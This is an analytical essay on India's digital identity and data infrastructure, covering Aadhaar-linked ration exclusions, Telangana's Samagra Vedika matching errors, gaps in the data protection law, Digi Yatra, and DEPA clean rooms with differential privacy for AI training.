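Telangana, in southern India, has gone further and used software to judge who qualifies for a ration card. Its system, Samagra Vedika, gathers records from across government and estimates which ones belong to the same person, a technique called entity resolution. If the software links a ration card to a car, for example, it can flag the household as too rich for subsidised grain.

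Tapasya, Kumar Sambhav and Divij Joshi investigated the system for Al Jazeera in 2024. They reported that Telangana had cancelled more than 1.86 million ration cards and rejected 142,086 new applications without notice between 2014 and 2019. They met Bismillah Bee, a widow in Hyderabad whose late husband, a rickshaw puller, had been recorded as a car owner, apparently because the system matched him to a man with a similar name. Officials accepted the software's record, and she had to prove that her family was poor.

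The state had said the cancellations removed fraudulent and ineligible claimants and saved public money. In April 2022 the Supreme Court ordered it to check the cancelled cards in the field. By that July, according to the investigation, 491,899 households had applied for a fresh check and officials had processed 205,734 of the applications, fewer than half. They found 15,471 eligible, or 7.5 per cent. That rate cannot be applied to all 1.86 million cards, because the households that applied were not a random sample and some of the cancellations predate the software. Amnesty International later tried to audit Samagra Vedika but could not get enough access to finish.

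Aadhaar does not seem to have caused the false matches. India's official *Economic Survey 2018–19* described Samagra Vedika as joining about 25 government datasets by name and address. A shared Aadhaar number would probably have told the two men apart, so a defender of Aadhaar could fairly cite the case in its favour. The same number would also have made the profile easier to assemble. In both Telangana and Jharkhand, officials treated a problem in the data as proof of fraud, cut people off without a hearing and left them to establish their innocence. An algorithm lets a state do this to many more households at once, for reasons the official at the counter may be unable to explain.

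### What Varma's answer covers

Varma says that he and his colleagues designed for people without digital access. In *Pramod Varma... on digital architecture and creating hope*, an interview with Dandekar, he estimated that 300 million Indians have no phone. An identity stored only in a phone wallet would have excluded far more people when Aadhaar began, so the team also put it on paper, with the signed QR code used for offline verification. People who cannot authenticate by themselves can get help from someone at a terminal. The payment system also accepts fingerprints, and Varma said that people without phones make 120 to 150 million fingerprint transactions a month.

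These provisions are real, and the printed code could have helped in Jharkhand, where a shop might have accepted it when the fingerprint reader failed. But the official fallback there was a one-time code sent to a phone. *Integrating Biometric Authentication in India's Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2022) notes that few ration users have a working number correctly linked to Aadhaar. In the 2019 survey, only 39 per cent of adult holders did. The state had chosen a safeguard that failed the people Varma says the design was meant to include. A printed code also doesn't help someone who never managed to enrol or whose ration card an official has cancelled.

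Assisted service has a different weakness at ration shops, where the person assisting is the dealer. Kotwal and Ramaswami, who describe themselves as former "enthusiastic cheerleaders" for Aadhaar, call this a contradiction, since Aadhaar was supposed to protect the poor from corrupt dealers. Customers who cannot read the screen have no way to tell whether the dealer is lying about the result of a fingerprint match. Drèze told The Wire that a few dealers pretended a successful match had failed and kept the grain.

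Varma also told Dandekar that infrastructure is necessary but not sufficient. A highway, he said, brings little activity if people have no cars or cannot drive, so other programmes must build awareness and uses. This argument fits bank accounts well, and the benefits there are considerable. Totapally and colleagues found that 49 per cent of people had used Aadhaar to obtain some service for the first time, and 80 per cent of welfare recipients said it had made their benefits more reliable. The argument fits rations in Jharkhand poorly, because the families who lost out there were already receiving rations and lost them when the infrastructure arrived.

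Another remark Varma made in the same interview applies better to Jharkhand. He said "we cannot force the speed on the society" and recommended small, low-risk steps each year. Jharkhand, by contrast, went from one district to most of the state in under a year.

### Can a designer disown compulsory use?

R. S. Sharma, formerly of UIDAI, defends Aadhaar more directly. At a book launch that Founding Fuel covered, he said that Aadhaar only gives people a unique identity and confirms online that they are who they claim to be. In his view, exclusion comes from how others use it, and whether to make it mandatory is a question of public policy.

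There is good evidence for this. When Andhra Pradesh paid workers on the rural jobs programme, it let officials take fingerprints on paper or vouch for someone the machine had rejected, and Muralidharan and colleagues report that this appears to have reduced exclusion significantly. Madhya Pradesh once designed a scheme in which people would authenticate once a year, away from the ration dealer, and receive bar-coded coupons for their grain, but dropped it just before launch. A state can therefore use biometrics more leniently than Jharkhand did. But Khera found 20,000 pensioners in Andhra Pradesh who still could not draw their pensions despite a working exemption system.

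Sharma's defence is weaker for failures in areas UIDAI controls. UIDAI sets the rules for enrolment, corrections and suspensions, so it cannot blame the food department when a bedridden man has no Aadhaar number or a child's number lapses.

Some compulsion also follows from Aadhaar's purpose, as Sharma describes it. He said the team began with two hypotheses, that many Indians had no verifiable identity document and that money was leaking from welfare programmes. A voluntary identity can solve the first problem, but it can do little about false names on a ration roll, because whoever profits from a false name won't volunteer it. To find those names, a government has to ask everyone to link a number and then act on the cards that remain unlinked. Drèze says that in practice officials set a deadline, postpone it until nobody takes it seriously, and eventually enforce it.

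Muralidharan and colleagues explain that a state that wants to remove false names may need to check each person's fingerprints only once, or every few years, rather than every month. It needs a check at every sale if people are to collect rations from any shop, because the system must then track what each person has already collected. Under pressure from the central government, Jharkhand's government chose to check at every sale in places where the network could not support it.

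UIDAI had influence over that choice because it licenses the agencies that use its service and can suspend them, as it did Airtel. It could presumably have required every welfare department to maintain a fallback that works without a phone or a signal, and to report how many people went home with nothing. Kotwal and Ramaswami complained in 2018 that UIDAI denied reports of exclusion without providing data, and maintained that it only provided a platform.

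## What changes when AI is built on this infrastructure

Varma made his case for joining AI to India Stack in a short keynote at the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Keynote by Dr. Pramod Varma* (2026), he said that AI's two most powerful ingredients are programmability and data, and that India now has both. India Stack is programmable because other software can call each part through its interfaces, so an AI agent could check who a customer is, fetch her degree certificate, get her signature and set up a monthly payment. The data comes from people and businesses using these systems. More than a billion people now "generate verifiable data trail", and businesses have produced billions of digitally signed tax invoices, which he compared to a goldmine.

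He also made what he called a bold prediction that in ten years, countries that put AI on top of digital public infrastructure (DPI) would have done "10x or 50x better" than countries without it. He gave no calculation for this.

Varma had earlier defended Aadhaar by saying that it holds very little data. The two positions are compatible because they concern different layers. The identity layer still holds little data, while tax authorities, banks and toll operators each hold part of the trail. UIDAI cannot read anyone's invoices. This is his best reply, and it describes the design correctly, but I don't find it very reassuring. A payment record is more useful to an AI developer when it certainly belongs to one real person, and the identity layer provides that certainty. Keeping little data at the centre also doesn't limit how much builds up elsewhere, and AI makes it easier to draw conclusions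 from scattered records, as Telangana did with Samagra Vedika.

Usha Ramanathan, a lawyer and long-standing critic of Aadhaar, raised the same worry before the summit in an interview with the AI Now Institute. She said that she and others had asked about "the convergence of data" in 2009 and never got answers. They wanted to know what would happen to people's information once many organizations could exchange it, and what companies would do with it. She sees "AI for development" as a repeat of Aadhaar, in which promoters sell a technology in the name of the poor, companies take the profits, and there is no feedback when the system fails.

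Ramanathan goes too far when she speaks of handing the data over to companies, because a company that authenticates a customer gets an answer about that customer, not a copy of the central repository. Her question about convergence is a good one, though, and Varma's keynote makes it more pressing. Both agree that Indians' data has become an economic resource, but they disagree about who controls it.

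### What the data protection law covers

Varma says the Digital Personal Data Protection (DPDP) Act of 2023 gives people "the right to control our own data". Most of that right had not yet taken effect when he spoke. The government notified the Act's rules on 14 November 2025, but most duties on companies and most individual rights were due to start only 18 months later. Republic World (2025) nevertheless described the notification as bringing the Act fully into operation.

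The Act's general rule is that an organisation needs a person's consent, which she can withdraw. This affects AI directly. Kawale and Aryan (2025), in *Training AI models using data may need a rethink*, reported that companies would have to remove training data where customers had not consented. But the Act has four exceptions that matter here:

- Under section 7, the state can use personal data to provide subsidies, benefits, certificates and licences without fresh consent, if the person consented to such a use before or if the data is already in a government database that the central government has notified.
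- Under section 17, the central government can exempt any state body from the Act on grounds such as national security and public order.
- Section 17 also exempts research and statistics, as long as nobody uses the data to make a decision about a particular person and the work meets prescribed standards.
- Section 3 leaves out personal data that the person has made public herself, or that someone else has a legal duty to publish.

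The first exception covers most of the welfare schemes in which people lost rations. Even if the Act had been in force, the widow in Hyderabad whom Samagra Vedika matched to a car owner probably could not have refused the matching. *The Structural Hole In India's Data Protection Law* (Chakravarty, 2026) criticises this power to process data without consent. *India's new data law enables surveillance, critics warn* (Krishnan, 2025) reports the wider complaint that the law expands government power.

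The exception for published data revives an older dispute over online lists of rural workers. If R. S. Sharma was right that the law requires these lists, an AI developer could train a model on them without anyone's consent. IAPP's *Scraping public data in India* finds this exception hard to reconcile with the government's insistence on consent. The research exception might cover a great deal of AI training or very little, depending on whether something like a bank's credit model counts as research.

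Varma's claim is therefore much stronger against a bank or a shopping site than against the state.

Consent also does not show whether a system works as its operator describes. Rajkotwala and Jadhav (2026), in *Before India Exports Digital Public Infrastructure, It Should Define It at Home*, point out that no Indian statute defines DPI, so classing a system as DPI does not subject it to extra safeguards. The DPDP Act requires annual audits and impact assessments only from organisations the government has designated as "significant data fiduciaries", so an operator without this designation can launch a system that serves the whole population without either.

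### Digi Yatra's two accounts of where the data went

Digi Yatra, for example, lets air travellers pass through check-in and security by face recognition. A non-profit company runs it, and the company's largest shareholder is the state-owned Airports Authority of India, with 26 per cent. According to Rajkotwala and Jadhav, Digi Yatra has processed the data of over 100 million people.

The government maintained that a passenger's data stayed on her phone and went only to the airports. Varma gives the same kind of assurance for India Stack, saying that data stays at the edge and is not pooled centrally. However, the original app was allegedly also sending data to Amazon cloud servers associated with Dataevolve, the private vendor that had built it, according to technical reporting in 2024. The foundation and the vendor have since gone to the Delhi High Court over who owns the software.

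The allegation, which concerns the original app, shows that a description of the architecture is worth little without an inspection. It does not prove that anyone misused a passenger's face, or show that federated designs fail in general. No law required an independent inspection before launch, and the discrepancy came to light only after millions of people had used the app. Digi Yatra's chief executive has said that he wants "DPI status" so that Digi Yatra can expand into hotels, offices and examinations.

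### How DEPA would train a model

The most developed answer to such problems is to enforce the rules with technology. On 31 October 2026, India's IT ministry launched a handbook on using DEPA, India Stack's data-sharing layer, to train AI. iSPIRT, the volunteer-based think tank that conceived DEPA in 2016, supported the launch. *Data Empowerment and Protection Architecture*, by Sundaram, Vaswani and colleagues, had proposed the training framework earlier. Varma is not a named author of that paper, and he did not write the iSPIRT posts that defend the framework.

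In one of those posts, iSPIRT's *DEPA is India's structural response to AI's prevailing political economy*, volunteer Raj Shekhar makes an argument about concentrated power that Varma's keynote leaves out. He argues that a few AI companies and rich countries dominate the field partly because only they can get valuable data and afford the safeguards. Smaller developers could compete, he says, if hospitals and banks could let others train AI on their records without giving up control of them. Varma came closest to this argument when he urged India to spread AI through its startups, which he said had grown in number from 1,000 in 2016 to 100,000.

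Suppose four hospitals want to let a startup train a model that detects tuberculosis. iSPIRT's *DEPA Private Inferencing* and the posts published with it describe roughly these steps:

1. The hospitals and the startup sign an electronic contract. It specifies the datasets, the permitted purpose, the privacy safeguards and any payment, in a form that software can enforce.
2. Each hospital strips out direct identifiers and encrypts its dataset. It also sets conditions for releasing the key.
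3. The startup opens a confidential clean room, a locked environment inside a processor, usually on a rented cloud server. The chip produces a signed proof of what code is running there, and the key service releases the keys only if that code is the approved code.
4. Software in the clean room decrypts the four datasets, joins them and trains the model, adding random noise as it goes. Each round of training uses up part of a fixed privacy budget, and when the budget runs out, training stops.
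5. Only the finished model and the logs leave the clean room. The startup can decrypt the model but never sees a patient's record.
6. An audit record links the contract, the datasets, the proof from the chip and the budget spent, with cryptographic checks that would reveal any later change.

At the handbook's launch, Ajay Kumar Sood, the government's principal scientific adviser, said that "the model travels to the data", according to webindia123's *MeitY launches DEPA handbook to enable secure data sharing for AI training* (2026). In the steps above, the model and the data both travel to the clean room. When several hospitals contribute data, the clean room becomes a temporary central pool, though nobody should be able to look into it. This is an improvement on emailing spreadsheets to a startup, but its safety depends on secure hardware of a kind that researchers have successfully attacked,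 as Agrawal and colleagues noted.

The hardware also limits Shekhar's argument about power. DEPA could widen access to data, but a startup that gets the hospitals' data still has to rent computers whose secure processors come from a few foreign firms such as Intel, AMD and NVIDIA. The demonstration needs a subscription to Microsoft's Azure cloud.

iSPIRT's volunteers are frank about the audit record. It can show who did what and when, but it cannot show that a model is fair, safe or correct, and it has no hold over anyone outside the system.

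The training system is also unfinished. Developers can try the code on iSPIRT's *DEPA for Training* page with sample tasks such as brain scans and credit risk, but iSPIRT warns that it "should not be used in production". Volunteers described the self-regulatory body that would oversee participants as "not fully fleshed out" in iSPIRT's *Open House on DPI for AI #4* and the posts before it. A related clean room is already in commercial use. A bank and a fintech company ran over 2 million queries through it in two weeks, each to check whether one of the fintech's customers already had an account at the bank. This shows that clean rooms can be fast and practical, but these were lookups, and no model was trained on the customers' data.

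### What a privacy budget guarantees

The noise in step 4 provides differential privacy, which limits how much one person's record can affect the result. Let D be the hospitals' data and D′ the same data with one patient's record removed. Let M be the training procedure and S any set of possible results. The procedure is differentially private if

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

and the same holds with D and D′ swapped. Here ε (epsilon) is the privacy budget, e is about 2.718, and δ (delta) is a small allowance for cases in which the main limit fails. A smaller ε means more privacy but also more noise, and so usually a less accurate model.

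With a privacy budget of 1 and δ set to zero, any result that would have had a 1 per cent chance without a woman's record can have at most a 2.72 per cent chance with it. If someone starts at even odds on whether she was in the tuberculosis data, seeing the model can raise those odds to at most 2.72 to 1, or a 73 per cent chance.

If the startup trains a second model on the same data, again with a budget of 1, the budgets add up to 2 and the odds can now reach e², or 7.39 to 1. *Differential Privacy Deployment Facts* illustrates the same rule with five queries at 0.4 each, which also add up to 2.

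| Total budget (ε) | Largest change in the odds (e^ε) | Highest certainty, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.72 | 73% |
| 2 (two runs at 1) | 7.39 | 88% |
| 3 | 20.1 | 95% |
| 10 | 22,026 | 99.995% |

These are worst cases, and real attackers usually fall well short of them. University of Washington's *Preserving the privacy of AI training data* cites official US guidance that a privacy budget below 1 generally keeps the risk low, and tests in which budgets as high as 3 still gave meaningful protection. But many real systems use budgets between 1 and 10, and at 10 the mathematical guarantee is almost meaningless. We therefore learn very little from a developer's claim that a model is "differentially private" unless we also know the budget.

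Privacy budgets have to be tracked for each person as well as each dataset. If a patient has records at two of the hospitals, a limit calculated for one record gives her less protection than stated. If the hospitals later sign separate contracts with other startups, someone has to add up the budgets across all the contracts.

Differential privacy also does not prevent some harms, even when the privacy budget is small. It hides whether one woman was in the data, but the model can still learn that people in her district or occupation often have tuberculosis, because training is meant to find such patterns. An insurer could use that pattern to charge her more even if her record was never in the data. Differential privacy also does not limit what the startup does with the finished model. A contract can forbid some uses, but once the model has left the clean room, someone has to notice a breach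 and go to court to enforce the contract.

### Permission and protection

DEPA began as a consent system that lets people withdraw their permission. The version for AI training drops the consent step. iSPIRT's volunteers have written that clean rooms make consent to data sharing unnecessary because no third party receives the raw data. But in his keynote, Varma had presented individual control as the best feature of the data trail.

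iSPIRT answered critics of the handbook in a second post, without naming them. By iSPIRT's account, they say that the handbook overlooks the people whom the data describes and benefits only institutions and model builders. They also say that it offers little that is new, since Finland and Britain already have secure environments for health data. The critics might well put their case more sharply than iSPIRT does.

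The reply's central claim is that "consent is permission, not protection". Millions of people have clicked "I agree" on terms that allowed AI training, and researchers have since extracted names, phone numbers and private medical discussions from the resulting models. Consent to training is also hard to withdraw. A company can delete a person's record, but its influence remains spread through the model, and removing that influence may require retraining the model from scratch.

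iSPIRT's best example comes from Canada, where a national stroke registry required hospitals to get each patient's consent before adding even a de-identified record. By iSPIRT's figures, 6.9 per cent of the patients who consented died in hospital, against 21.7 per cent of those who did not. A model trained on the registry would have badly underestimated how dangerous strokes are. The volunteers fear the same for India's rural poor, who could disappear from medical AI if every clinic had to collect consent electronically.

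I think the example is a good argument against requiring everyone to opt in. Someone dying of a stroke can't sign a form, so the sickest patients would be left out even if none of them objected. But telling people and letting them opt out would keep those patients in the registry and still respect those who refuse, so the example doesn't rule that out. The slogan also doesn't show that permission is unnecessary. A clean room protects a patient from exposure, while consent lets her decide whether a company should profit from her records, and a system could offer both. iSPIRT itself says that consent should remain where the law requires it.

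Whether the DPDP Act applies may depend on whether de-identified records still count as personal data. iSPIRT says its system is for de-identified datasets, but its volunteers warn that such data is often easy to link back to individuals. If they are right, the Act may well still apply.

iSPIRT has the stronger argument on novelty. Aadhaar did not invent biometrics either, and a standard contract could spare hospitals a lot of negotiation. In one brain-tumour project, 71 institutions spent years on legal agreements and custom software. iSPIRT answers the question of who benefits by pointing to "data collaboratives", organisations that would bargain for many people at once and could pass royalties on to them. However, nothing obliges the collaboratives to share royalties, and iSPIRT's volunteers expect most of them to be for-profit businesses.

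### AI in public services

Varma does not appear to have answered Ramanathan or the handbook's critics directly. The *DPI-AI Framework*, which the Centre for Digital Public Infrastructure published with a university in Bangalore in February 2026, is the closest to a reply from an institution he helps lead, but it should not be read as his personal view. It mainly proposes keeping AI outside the identity and payment systems, in a separate layer that connects to them through shared standards. This layer has three parts. "AI blocks" each do one task that others can audit. "DPI workflows" combine those blocks with policy rules, data access and human oversight. "Public agents" deal with citizens and officials, while an institution remains accountable for what they do.

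In a ration card system, one block might estimate whether a cardholder and a car owner are the same person. The workflow would send a doubtful match to an official before anyone cancelled the card, and a public agent would tell the family the reason for the decision and how to appeal. That would be far better than what happened in Telangana. This design would also keep each decision traceable and let a government replace a bad model without rebuilding the rest of the system.

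But human oversight helps only if the official is willing to overrule the software, and the officials who dealt with the widow in Hyderabad were not. Supporters of DPI recognise the danger. On the panel after Varma's keynote, reported in Digital Watch's *Panel Discussion AI in Digital Public Infrastructure (DPI) India AI Impact Summit* (2026), Hans Wijayasuriya, representing Sri Lanka's government, warned that bias and opacity at scale "would mean harm at scale". Robert Opp of the UN Development Programme said that a government that measures only efficiency will probably rush ahead and leave people out. Jharkhand did much the same with its ration shops in 2017, without using AI.
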